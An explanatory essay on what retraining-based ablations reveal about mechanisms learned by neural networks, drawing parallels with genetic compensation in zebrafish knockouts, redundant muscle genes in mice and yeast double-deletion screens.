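# Training-procedure ablations as evidence about learned mechanisms

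## What retraining with something removed measures

A training ablation is a machine learning experiment in which researchers retrain a model with one ingredient removed or changed, and compare the result with what the full recipe gives. The ingredient can be a part of the network, some of the training data, or a term in the quantity that training minimises. Engineers run these experiments to decide whether to keep an ingredient. Researchers also use them to study how a model computes its answers, but this requires more steps of inference and is easier to get wrong. Without further evidence, poor performance after retraining does not show that the missing ingredient was responsible for the original model's performance, and good performance does not show that the ingredient had no role in it. Geneticists have long argued over the same inference, because organisms that lack a gene often develop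 normally.

### Models, training and seeds

A model here is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an image or text encoded as numbers, combines those numbers with the weights through a series of layers, and produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what kind they are, and how they connect.

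A network's weights start out random, so its output is useless at first. During training, a program feeds the network examples and computes a loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The optimiser is the rule for these shifts, and its settings include the size of each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

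Two training runs of the same recipe end with different weights because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times, varying only the initial weights and data order. They distinguish the "artifact", one particular set of weights, from the "procedure" that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data, the method for choosing initial weights and the loss.

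Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to these lists. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head computes which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy from them. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Induction heads matter for in-context learning, which is the ability to perform a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights.

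The induction head is part of a mechanism, the internal computation by which a particular trained model produces a behaviour. The experiments below are meant to reveal mechanisms.

### Two experiments under one name

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, trace the technical use of "ablation" to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed removing components from a complex system to see how its performance changed. They observe that most ablation studies in deep learning make the change before training, few make it afterwards, and the usual aim is to justify a new design. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside models, mostly use the word for test-time ablation, in which they remove or overwrite part of a trained model and measure its behaviour without further training.

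Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, borrowed the method from neuroscience, where experimenters damage brain tissue in a controlled way. Their small network recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Cutting off one of its units reduced its accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while cutting off another reduced it by only 1.4. They also damaged and then retrained a much larger image classifier. It regained most of the lost accuracy within a single round of training, even with up to 80% of the filters in a layer removed. The same damage can therefore have a large or small measured effect, depending on whether the network is retrained afterwards.

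Training offers more places to intervene than a finished model does:

- The architecture: leave out a layer, a type of connection, or the signal that marks word order.
- The data: leave out certain documents, or every sentence of a certain kind.
- The loss: drop a term, or add a penalty that discourages some internal structure.
- The optimiser: change the step size, or switch off weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero.
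- The activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations at set values throughout training, a technique they call clamping, so that the rest of the network had to learn around them.

Clamping comes closest to removing a mechanism because it acts on the computation itself, while the other interventions act on the conditions under which the mechanism might arise.

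### The two quantities

Training can be written as a function $A(c, s)$. It takes a configuration $c$ (architecture, data, loss and optimiser) and a seed $s$, and returns weights. Let $B$ be some measure of behaviour, such as accuracy, and let $c \setminus x$ be the configuration without ingredient $x$. A training ablation estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_s\, B(A(c \setminus x,\, s)) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_s\, B(A(c,\, s))$$

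where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds. A test-time ablation takes one finished set of weights $w$, removes a component $m$, and measures

$$B(w \setminus m) \;-\; B(w).$$

The first formula needs an average because each run is a noisy observation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the output of a model retrained on part of its data as an expected value plus an error term, which comes from the initial weights and the data order and averages to zero. Comparing one run with $x$ to one without it therefore gives the difference between two noisy numbers. This noise matters most when effects are small. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, discount an earlier result for this reason. That result suggested that deleting every word except the nouns from a context can help a language model, but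 it appeared only when the experimenters retrained the model, and the differences in loss were small enough for run-to-run variation to matter.

Averaging over many runs takes a lot of compute. Each of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, which helps explain why experimenters often use only a few seeds. Some designs get more information from each run. When both arms of a comparison start from the same pretrained checkpoints, Sellam and colleagues pair the runs that share a checkpoint and estimate how strongly their errors are correlated. Changing the architecture usually rules out pairing because the two networks cannot share a checkpoint, so the arms are treated as independent samples.

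An average can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) identified training examples that drastically change the distribution of outcomes across runs without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose every run scores 80% with $x$, while without it half the runs score 60% and half score 100%. Removing $x$ spreads the scores out but leaves their mean at 80%, so the formula gives zero.

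The test-time formula also leaves "removed" undefined. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common choices: set the component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, add noise, or insert the value from a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead inserts the constant that minimizes the loss, so that harm from a poorly chosen replacement value is not attributed to the component. Later components may also adjust to the missing signal while the model is running, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that the measured drop can then understate what the component did.

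Statisticians have drawn the same distinction for the input variables of a predictive model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the loss of one fixed model with a variable scrambled, divided by its ordinary loss; a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. What they call "algorithm reliance" compares a model fitted with the variable to one fitted without it. They note that because this measure compares two models, it doesn't show how much either one relies on the variable. They propose "model class reliance", the range of reliance across all models of a given type that predict about as well as a chosen benchmark.

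Even a perfectly averaged training ablation describes how models turn out on average, not what would have happened to one particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that standard methods for tracing behaviour back to training data likewise predict how a new model would behave on average after retraining. To ask how a specific model would have turned out with different data, one has to keep the initial weights and data order fixed and change only the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that researchers commonly confuse the two settings.

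### From the recipe to the mechanism

In these formulas, $x$ is part of the training procedure and $m$ is part of the trained model. Drawing a conclusion about $m$ from the removal of $x$ requires assumptions that behavioural scores cannot check. If a behaviour disappears after retraining without $x$, crediting $m$ requires assuming that removing $x$ prevented $m$ and did not damage the behaviour in some other way. If the behaviour survives, dismissing $m$ requires assuming that the retrained model does not contain $m$ and that the original model worked the same way as the retrained one.

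Olsson and colleagues had an unusually good argument for the step. An induction head needs information about which token came before each earlier token, and in a standard transformer a head in a previous layer supplies it. A one-layer transformer therefore cannot form an induction head. One-layer models also don't show the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that deeper models show early in training. Olsson and colleagues regard this as weak evidence on its own, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

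A more targeted experiment gave each head one extra trainable number that let it mix the information it matches against at each token with that from the previous token. This supplies exactly what a single layer lacks for induction, and very little else. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the plain comparison of depths, but it shows that induction heads are a minimal mechanism for the improvement, and larger models could have others.

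### Four claims that run together

Discussions of ablation results tend to slide between four statements:

1. This model uses $m$.
2. The model could not have learned the behaviour without $m$.
3. Every model trained this way needs $m$.
4. Ingredient $x$ causes $m$ to form.

Whether learning required a mechanism and whether the finished model uses it are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. Learning might require a mechanism early in training that the finished model no longer uses. Or the finished model might use a mechanism that it could easily have done without.

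An invented example illustrates the second possibility. A network classifies photographs of five kinds of animal using two branches. One branch receives the animal's outline (route A), the other receives small patches of its coat (route B), and either is enough for the task. Outlines are quicker to learn, so ordinary training produces a model that relies on route A, while route B stays close to its random starting state. This model is right 95% of the time. When experimenters switch off route A in the finished model, accuracy falls to 20%, the same as random guessing. They then train a new network without route A from the start. It learns to classify the animals by their coats and reaches 94%.

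The test-time ablation gives a difference of −75 points and the training ablation gives −1. Both are correct.

The fall to 20% shows that this model uses route A and that nothing else in its finished weights could replace it. It doesn't show that the model needed route A to learn the skill, because the weights had already adapted to having that route. The 94% shows that a network can learn the skill without outlines, but the ordinary model may still have used them.

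Whether every model trained in the ordinary way needs route A is harder to establish. The fall to 20% comes from one seed, so testing this would require switching off route A in many finished models. The 94% result rules out only the stronger claim that no good solution exists without route A. Setting the outline branch of the original two-branch network to zero and copying in the coat-reading weights gives a network of the original type that scores 94% without using outlines. In the terms of Fisher and colleagues, the low end of model class reliance is close to no reliance. Ordinary training might still never produce such a network, and every model it does produce might lose most of its accuracy without route A.

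Neither number is evidence about what causes route A to form. To find the cause, the experimenters would have to vary part of the training setup, such as the share of photographs with a clean outline, and measure how much each finished model depends on route A.

The example also assumes that the retrained network works by route B, which a real experiment would have to establish. The network could have scored 94% by some third route that nobody thought of. A score of only 40% would also be ambiguous, because route A might be indispensable or the smaller network might have needed a different step size.

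Removing a component from a trained network can lower accuracy much more than training without that component from the start. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied networks that label every position along a simulated genome. Removing the blocks that let each position use information from distant ones lowered a trained network's accuracy by 0.3511. A network trained without those blocks was 0.0423 less accurate than the full network, about an eighth of the first drop. On real human genetic data, the drop from removal was 16 times the drop from retraining.

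Tian also found the other route, which ran through the networks' normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations using averages over the whole sequence, so every position receives a summary of all the others. Some of them sat inside the removed blocks. A network trained without the blocks learned to use the summary from the remaining normalisation layers, while the damaged network, whose weights had been fitted with the blocks in place, could not. When Tian closed this route by computing the averages separately at each position, the two drops in performance were 0.4371 and 0.3741. With only three seeds per condition the exact ratios are rough, but the contrast is far too large for that to matter. The result also shows that the two kinds of ablation need not disagree. In this task they disagreed when a second route was available to a network that could learn to use it.

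The two experiments can rank parts differently. DETR's developers retrained the model, a transformer that locates objects in images, without its encoder, the stage that processes the image features. This lowered average precision by 3.9 points, while removing other parts lowered it by about 8. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the encoder's attention to be the least sensitive of the parts they tested in the finished model, but it was the most sensitive. Zeroing half of its attention weights lowered a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects by 39 points. The comparison is loose, since the metrics differ and zeroing random weights is not the same as deleting a stage, but the retraining results still led to a badly wrong prediction about the finished model.

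### The comparison with gene knockouts

A knockout is an organism whose genome has been altered so that one gene no longer works, usually from conception. In their work on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues set the output of one attention head at a time to zero in a trained model. They called this "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment", since in both cases researchers remove a part and learn about its function from what changes.

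That is a fair description of the logic, but the timing fits retraining better. A knockout mouse develops from a single cell without the gene, so every later stage takes place in the gene's absence, with whatever compensation that allows. A network trained without a component has the same kind of history. Zeroing a head in a finished model is more like a lesion in an adult brain, the comparison *Causal Abstraction* draws, because the system developed with the part in place and has no chance to reorganise before the measurement. A healthy knockout animal is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the 94% in the animal-photograph example. The gene may ordinarily do nothing that matters, or something else may have taken over its function during development.

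## Zebrafish mutants that develop normally: the dispute over compensation

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually encodes a protein. A cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (transcription), then translates the messenger RNA into the protein. A knockdown temporarily reduces the messenger RNA or the protein without changing the DNA, unlike a knockout. In the 2000s, the usual knockdown reagent in zebrafish was the morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that binds to a particular messenger RNA and blocks its translation or processing. Researchers inject it into the embryo at the one-cell stage.

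In zebrafish, knocking out a gene often does less harm than knocking it down, even though a knockout removes the protein more completely. Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, bred fish with mutations in more than 20 genes, one gene per line. Mutations in only a small proportion of these genes caused defects in the embryo. For ten genes, the mutants lacked defects that other researchers had reported after knockdown with morpholinos. Kok and colleagues then compared published knockdowns with mutants from the Sanger Zebrafish Mutation Project, and about 80% of the knockdown defects did not appear in the mutants.

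Kok and colleagues thought it unlikely that the mutants had kept some gene function, or that messenger RNA from the mother had let them develop normally, so they suspected the morpholinos. A morpholino can harm an embryo by binding to the wrong messenger RNA or by being toxic, and geneticists call such harm an off-target effect. They proposed using mutants to define what a gene does, and relying on a morpholino only once it reproduces the mutant's defects.

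In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) had already concluded that the defects they once reported from knocking down the gene *pak4* were false. Their earlier result had passed a respected control called RNA rescue, in which experimenters supply replacement messenger RNA and check that the defect goes away. But when they mutated the gene, the fish grew up normal and fertile.

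### A mutant that resists the knockdown

Later in 2015, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues showed in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* that knockdown had correctly indicated the function of at least one gene, *egfl7*, which encodes a protein secreted by the cells that line blood vessels. Knocking down the gene in zebrafish, frogs and human cells had disrupted vessel formation, but mice with a mutated copy had no obvious defects.

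Rossi and colleagues made a small deletion in the zebrafish gene *egfl7*. The deletion scrambled the protein from its 49th amino acid onwards and cut it short at the 77th, whereas the normal protein has 277. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain haemorrhages. Otherwise their vessels looked normal, and they grew into fertile adults. In contrast, embryos that received the *egfl7* morpholino had severe vessel defects.

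The decisive test was to give the morpholino to the mutants. Rossi and colleagues crossed parents that each carried one normal and one mutated copy of the gene, so about a quarter of the offspring had two mutated copies, half had one and a quarter had none. They injected the offspring with 1 nanogram of morpholino, picked out 32 embryos with vessel defects, and only then determined their genotypes. If the mutation made no difference, about 8 of the 32 should have had two mutated copies. Only 3 did, while 12 had one and 17 had none. The contrast was sharper at half the dose, where only 1 of 42 embryos with defects had two mutated copies, compared with 8 of 10 normal-looking embryos.

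An off-target effect does not explain this pattern. If the morpholino had damaged vessels by acting on something other than *egfl7*, it would have harmed the mutants as often as their siblings. A shortened protein that still worked probably does not explain the mutants' health either, because the morpholino would have removed that protein and exposed the defect. Rossi and Kontarakis (2021) argue in *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* that plain redundancy also does not fit. If another gene already did the same job in normal fish, knocking down *egfl7* in those fish would have been harmless. The mutants must therefore have developed in a way that no longer depended on Egfl7.

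This argument applies only to low doses. Morpholinos often activate *p53*, a gene involved in the response to cellular damage, and geneticists treat a rise in *p53* as a warning of off-target effects. With the *egfl7* morpholino, *p53* stayed at its normal level at 1 nanogram but rose at 2 and 4. A laboratory that injected 4 nanograms could have seen both a real defect and an artefact.

CRISPR interference, a second kind of knockdown, gave the same vessel defects. It uses a disabled DNA-cutting protein that binds to the gene and obstructs transcription. This lowered *egfl7* messenger RNA by about 60%, while a control version aimed at the other DNA strand neither lowered it nor caused the defects.

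Rossi and colleagues measured more than 6,000 proteins in the mutants and in normal embryos. Only Emilin3a differed significantly, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. The mutants also had more messenger RNA from the genes *emilin3a*, *emilin3b* and *emilin2a*, but embryos given either kind of knockdown did not. The Emilins share a functional region with Egfl7, which made them plausible substitutes for it.

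Adding Emilins protected many knockdown embryos. With the morpholino alone, 69% of embryos lacked circulation, compared with 19% of those that also received normal *egfl7* messenger RNA, 37% with Emilin2 and 35% with Emilin3. The mutated *egfl7* messenger RNA gave no protection.

So Emilins can partly replace Egfl7 when an experimenter supplies them. To show that they do so in the mutants, one would have to remove them and see whether the vessel defects appear. Rossi and Kontarakis describe another group's experiment of this kind on the gene *nid1a*. Knocking down *nid1a* shortens the fish's body, but *nid1a* mutants have normal bodies and higher levels of two related genes, *nid1b* and *nid2a*. When the experimenters knocked down those two genes in the mutants, the short body appeared.

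### Mixed results and new rules

Other researchers have repeated the resistance test on other genes, with mixed results. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports that mutants of *tmem33*, another gene involved in vessel growth, were less sensitive to the *tmem33* morpholino than normal embryos were. *Comparison of Zebrafish tmem88a mutant and morpholino knockdown phenotypes* reports that the *tmem88a* morpholino reduced red blood cells in mutants just as it did in normal embryos, and that expression of the gene's closest relative had not risen in the mutants. At least part of the knockdown defect must therefore come from something other than the loss of *tmem88a*.

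The 80% mismatch that Kok and colleagues reported is thus probably a mixture of false knockdown defects and compensated mutants. Working out the proportions would require a resistance test for each gene.

Stainier, Raz and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*, a group of 19 researchers, set out rules that allow for both. They advise using a morpholino alongside a mutant of the same gene. If the knockdown is more severe, they list four possible reasons:

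- The mother's messenger RNA rescued the mutant, whereas the morpholino blocked that messenger RNA too.
- The morpholino had off-target effects.
- The mutation left the gene partly working.
- The mutant compensated and the knockdown embryo did not.

The guidelines' main control is the one from the *egfl7* study. Researchers inject the morpholino into embryos that have no working copy of the gene, or that lack the morpholino's binding site. Any defect beyond the mutant's own is then off-target. If the morpholino causes a defect in normal embryos but not in the mutants, compensation becomes a likely explanation. The guidelines also call for a second knockdown method, rescue experiments, a range of doses and particular caution above 5 nanograms.

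Removing only the morpholino's binding site gives a cleaner test. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) describes making small mutations in a non-coding part of the gene, so that the morpholino can no longer attach but the gene should keep working. An embryo whose gene still works has nothing to compensate for, so any harm the morpholino still causes is off-target.

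### How a broken gene can raise its relatives

The knockdown embryos had lost about 80% of their Egfl7 protein, but their *emilin* expression did not rise, so a shortage of the protein did not seem to be the trigger. Rossi and colleagues found the same pattern with *vegfaa*, another gene for vessel growth. Expression of its relative *vegfab* rose in mutants, but not after a knockdown or when they left *vegfaa* intact and blocked the Vegfaa protein's function directly.

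El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, traced the trigger to the faulty messenger RNA. They propose roughly this sequence:

1. A mutation shifts the way the cell reads the gene and creates a stop signal too early in the sequence.
2. The cell still transcribes the gene, which produces a faulty messenger RNA.
3. The cell's quality-control machinery detects the early stop and breaks the messenger RNA down.
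4. Decay proteins, possibly guided by fragments of the messenger RNA, enter the nucleus and bind to genes with a similar sequence.
5. They recruit proteins that alter the packaging of the DNA there, and transcription of those genes increases.

Geneticists call this response transcriptional adaptation. It counts as compensation only if one of the extra proteins can perform the missing protein's function. The fourth step is the least certain.

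The evidence for the role of decay is strong. El-Brolosy and colleagues observed the response in mutants of six zebrafish genes and in mouse cells with mutations in four others. When they gave four of the zebrafish mutants normal messenger RNA for the missing protein, expression of the related genes stayed high. Two mutations that created an early stop codon but left the messenger RNA largely intact triggered no response. Disabling *upf1*, a gene needed for decay, abolished the response in all three mutants they tested.

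They also produced the response in normal embryos, which had working copies of all their genes. They injected *hif1ab* or *vegfaa* messenger RNA that lacked its protective cap and so decayed quickly, and expression of the related genes rose. A version built to resist decay had no effect.

El-Brolosy and colleagues then made mutants with no messenger RNA to decay, by deleting either the promoter (the stretch of DNA needed to start transcription) or the entire gene. For *hbegfa*, *vegfaa* and *alcama*, expression of the related gene no longer rose, and the fish had more severe defects. Fish without *hbegfa* had slow circulation, and fish without the *alcama* promoter had an elongated heart chamber. Neither defect occurs in fish with a small mutation in the same gene.

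Fish without any of the *egfl7* gene had pronounced vessel defects, as the early knockdowns had suggested. This result is harder to interpret than the others. Expression of the *emilin* genes still rose, though less than before, so decay may not be the only trigger. Deleting all of *egfl7* also removes a gene inside it that encodes a microRNA, a type of regulatory RNA. Earlier mouse work that Rossi and colleagues cite had attributed vessel defects at this location to the microRNA. Its loss could also explain some of the damage in the fish, but not why El-Brolosy and colleagues saw the same pattern in other genes and in mouse cells.

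Ma, Zhu and colleagues published a competing account at the same time, *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components* (2019). They also identified the faulty messenger RNA as the trigger, but in their model the early stop signal is enough and the RNA doesn't have to decay. They found no role for *upf1* and saw no response when they injected uncapped RNA.

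Sztal and Stainier, in *Transcriptional adaptation* (2020), suggest that Ma and colleagues looked too late, because too little of the RNA was left at 1.5 days after fertilisation compared with 6 hours. This explanation is plausible, though Stainier is not neutral, having led the rival experiments. The paper also describes experiments in worms in which blocking one decay protein stopped the response to mutations in one gene but not in another, so there may be more than one route to the response.

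On either account, the fish compensate because of how the experimenters broke the gene. Of two fish that equally lack the same protein, the one with a small mutation may develop normally while the one with a deleted gene does not. The healthy mutant is therefore misleading evidence about what the protein does. Similarly, "the configuration without $x$" in the formula for a training ablation is incomplete until one specifies how the experimenter removed $x$.

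Some compensation does start with the loss of the protein's function. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) gives the example of the mouse protein RPL22, which normally represses the gene for a closely related protein. Without RPL22, the related protein increases and takes over its role. A knockdown can help identify such feedback, because it should also increase the related protein. For example, the proteins HDAC-1 and HDAC-2 each increase after either a knockout or a knockdown of the other.

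### Changed expression without a rescue

Increased expression of a related gene does not show that the gene has restored the lost function. In *vegfaa* mutants, *vegfab* expression rises, but certain arteries still sprout abnormally, although the defect is milder than in fish without the *vegfaa* promoter.

Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, compared three mutations of the worm gene *clh-1*, which encodes a channel for chloride ions:

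| Mutation | Related genes, relative to normal | Body shape | Average offspring (normal: 250) | Response to nose touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ok658* (early stop) | *clh-4* at 2.1 times | Normal | 205 | Impaired |
| *qa901* (early stop) | *clh-2* at 0.31 and *clh-4* at 0.47 times | Wide and short | 261 | Impaired |
| *qa900* (no early stop) | Unchanged | Widest and shortest | 106 | Impaired |

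The two mutations with an early stop changed the expression of related genes in different ways, and *qa901* lowered it. Animals with either mutation had milder defects in body shape and fertility than those with *qa900*, but they responded no better to touch. A researcher who tested only touch would have concluded that nothing had compensated, and one who counted only the offspring of *qa901* would have concluded that the gene had no role in fertility. The link between the changes in expression and the milder defects is only a correlation, since the three deletions remove different parts of *clh-1*.

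It is unclear how often transcriptional adaptation explains a healthy mutant. Rossi and Kontarakis note that many zebrafish papers attribute the mildness of mutant defects to it, but only some test the connection. Fish without a working *chsy1* gene are viable and fertile, although published knockdowns of the gene caused severe defects. However, *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* reports no increase in the expression of the related genes measured.

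Compensation can also occur without the decay of messenger RNA. Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, studied a gene whose loss causes nerve disease in humans. When they mutated the gene in embryos, the resulting fish had damaged motor nerves. Mutants bred from those fish were healthy and resisted the morpholino, and the activity of many other genes had changed. But the mutant messenger RNA had not noticeably declined, so decay could not have been the trigger. The timing also differs from the *egfl7* case, where the activity of the *emilin* genes rose even in freshly mutated embryos. Most of the first *slc25a46* fish died before adulthood, so the survivors that bred may have passed on helpful variants elsewhere in their genomes.

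The response can depend on age too. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) describes transcriptional adaptation among the genes for amyloid precursor protein. The response appeared in zebrafish and in human cells at an early stage of becoming neurons, but not in more mature neurons or in the adult zebrafish brain. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of the zebrafish work, mentions the reverse pattern, with compensation in older fish and none in younger ones. So measuring related genes at a single age can miss the response.

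### What geneticists ask of a healthy knockout

A normal-looking mutant now prompts several further experiments, because each possible explanation predicts something different:

| Possible explanation | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The mutated gene still works | Sequence its messenger RNA, look for the protein, and make a second mutation elsewhere in the gene |
| The mother's messenger RNA covered the loss | Breed mutants from mothers that also lack the gene |
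| The knockdown defect was false | Give the knockdown reagent to mutants, or to embryos without its binding site, and see whether the defect persists |
| Faulty messenger RNA triggered compensation | Delete the promoter or the whole gene and see whether a defect appears |
| The missing protein normally restrains a related gene | See whether the related gene also rises after a knockdown |
| A related gene has taken over | Reduce that gene in the mutant and see whether the defect returns |

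Sztal and Stainier recommend starting with a deletion of the whole gene, which is easy to design and check and leaves no messenger RNA to trigger the response. If a defect appears, smaller mutations can show whether the deletion also removed something else that mattered, as it may have done with the microRNA inside *egfl7*. Another option is to delete the sequence for an essential part of the protein without shifting the reading frame, which usually avoids decay of the messenger RNA.

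Mutants that do show a defect need checking too. *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?* (Balciunas, 2018) warns of confirmation bias when a mutant has the defect its makers expected, and advises making a second, independent mutation.

Some mutants will still look normal after all of these tests. It is then reasonable to conclude, as Law and Sargent did about *pak4*, that the fish can do without the gene, although removing it together with a related gene may still reveal a function the two share.

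## Muscle genes in mice and deletions in yeast: redundancy and unintended changes

If two genes can do the same job, removing either one may do no visible harm, so the direct test is to remove both. Mouse geneticists did this in the early 1990s with two genes that direct embryonic cells to become muscle, and their result shaped the standard account for a decade. Researchers then found that the mutations had also disturbed a third gene.

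### Two muscle genes and a third beside them

*MyoD*, *Myf5*, *Mrf4* and *myogenin* encode four related proteins that switch on other genes. Weintraub (1993), in *The MyoD family and myogenesis*, describes how many kinds of cell turn into muscle when experimenters force them to produce these proteins. One might therefore expect a mouse without MyoD to have very little muscle.

Rudnicki, Braun and colleagues (1992), in *Inactivation of MyoD in mice*, bred mice without working MyoD and found them viable and fertile. Their muscle looked normal under the microscope and contained normal amounts of muscle-specific messenger RNA. However, after birth the mutants had more *Myf5* messenger RNA than normal mice. In a normal embryo, *Myf5* expression drops at about day 12 of gestation, just as *MyoD* messenger RNA first appears, so Rudnicki and colleagues suggested that MyoD represses *Myf5*. If so,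 the missing protein caused the rise in *Myf5*, unlike in transcriptional adaptation, which starts with the faulty messenger RNA.

As with the zebrafish genes, the rise alone did not show that *Myf5* had taken over. Mice without *Myf5* also had apparently normal muscle, although they had abnormal ribs and died around birth. Rudnicki, Schnegelsberg and colleagues (1993) therefore interbred the two kinds of mutant, as they describe in *MyoD or Myf-5 is required for the formation of skeletal muscle*. Mice that lacked both genes were born alive but could not move and soon died. They had no skeletal muscle and no detectable muscle-specific messenger RNA. Since each single mutant had apparently normal muscle, this loss was far greater than the effects of the two single mutations added together. Muscle formation seemed to need at least one of the two genes, and either seemed to be enough.

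*Myf5* and *Mrf4* are close neighbours on the same chromosome, and knocking out *Mrf4* can also disrupt *Myf5*. *Different MRF4 Knockout Alleles Differentially Disrupt Myf-5 Expression* discusses three *Mrf4* knockouts of similar design. One left the mice viable, while another killed all of them. The lethal knockout also eliminated *Myf5* messenger RNA, and the mice developed just like *Myf5* mutants, so their deaths were poor evidence about *Mrf4*.

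*Know Your Neighbors* explains how knocking out one mouse gene can unintentionally change the expression of another. The usual method was to delete part of the gene and insert a gene for drug resistance, which lets experimenters select the cells that carry the change. But a stretch of DNA can help control genes some distance away, so deleting it or inserting new DNA beside it may change the expression of those genes too.

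Lina Kassar-Duchossoy, Shahragim Tajbakhsh and colleagues found that the methods used to knock out *Myf5* had also inhibited *Mrf4*, as the Institut Pasteur announced in *Stem Cells and Skeletar Muscle* (2004). They compared three *Myf5* mutations that affected *Mrf4* to different degrees, each in mice that also lacked *MyoD*. Skeletal muscle formed only when *Mrf4* expression remained intact. All these mice lacked the Myf5 and MyoD proteins, so the absence of those proteins could not explain why some had muscle and others had none.

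| Genes removed | State of *Mrf4* | Skeletal muscle |
|---|---|---|
| *MyoD* | Not targeted | Apparently normal |
| *Myf5*, early knockouts | Inhibited | Apparently normal |
| *MyoD* and *Myf5*, 1993 | Inhibited | None |
| *MyoD* and *Myf5*, 2004 | Intact | Some |

The 1993 experiment was thus closer to a triple knockout than a double one. It is still evidence for redundancy, because muscle forms when either *MyoD* or *Myf5* is present, but the conclusion that no other gene could start the process was wrong. Mrf4 is only a partial substitute, however. *Master control*, a review of how mammals regulate *MyoD*, notes that without the other two proteins Mrf4 cannot drive muscle formation in the later, fetal stage of development.

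More mice of the 1993 type would not have revealed the error, because they all would have carried the same unintended change. Measuring *Mrf4* in the mutants or making the *Myf5* mutation in several different ways could have revealed it. Tajbakhsh warned more generally that gene targeting "may hide the actions of other nearby genes".

### Removing yeast genes one at a time and in pairs

Baker's yeast is a single-celled organism with about 6,000 genes, and geneticists have deleted nearly all of them, one at a time. About a fifth are essential, meaning that a cell missing any one of them cannot live in rich medium, a broth with plentiful nutrients. Deleting any one of the others usually has no obvious effect.

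Some of these genes may not be needed in a rich broth. *Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks* gives the example of an enzyme that digests one nutrient and is not needed while others are available. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, therefore grew the deletion strains under many kinds of chemical and environmental stress. Across 1,144 assays, 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

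A gene counted toward the 97% even if deleting it only slightly slowed growth in one condition, so the result does not mean that cells need 97% of their genes in any strong sense. With more than a thousand assays, the percentage also depends on how large a change the experimenters treat as real. But the result does undermine the inference that a gene is useless because a strain without it is healthy. Harrison, Papp and colleagues (2007), in *Plasticity of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast*, separate two reasons why a gene may seem dispensable. The cell may not need the gene in that environment, or something else may compensate for its loss. Changing the environment tests the first reason, and deleting a second gene tests the other.

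To interpret a double deletion, one needs a prediction for two genes that have nothing to do with each other. Yeast geneticists usually multiply the effects of the single deletions. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the growth of the two single mutants as fractions of normal growth, and $f_{ab}$ the growth of the double mutant. The genetic interaction is

$$\varepsilon = f_{ab} - f_a f_b.$$

Suppose each single mutant grows at 90% of the normal rate. The predicted rate for the double mutant is then 81%. If it grows at 40%, $\varepsilon = -0.41$, a negative interaction, and if it grows at 90%, $\varepsilon = +0.09$, a positive one. In the extreme negative case, called synthetic lethality, cells survive either deletion but not both.

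In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) used automated breeding to make about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. Cells die without an essential gene, so for most essential genes they used mutations that weaken the protein at certain temperatures instead of deleting the gene. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions.

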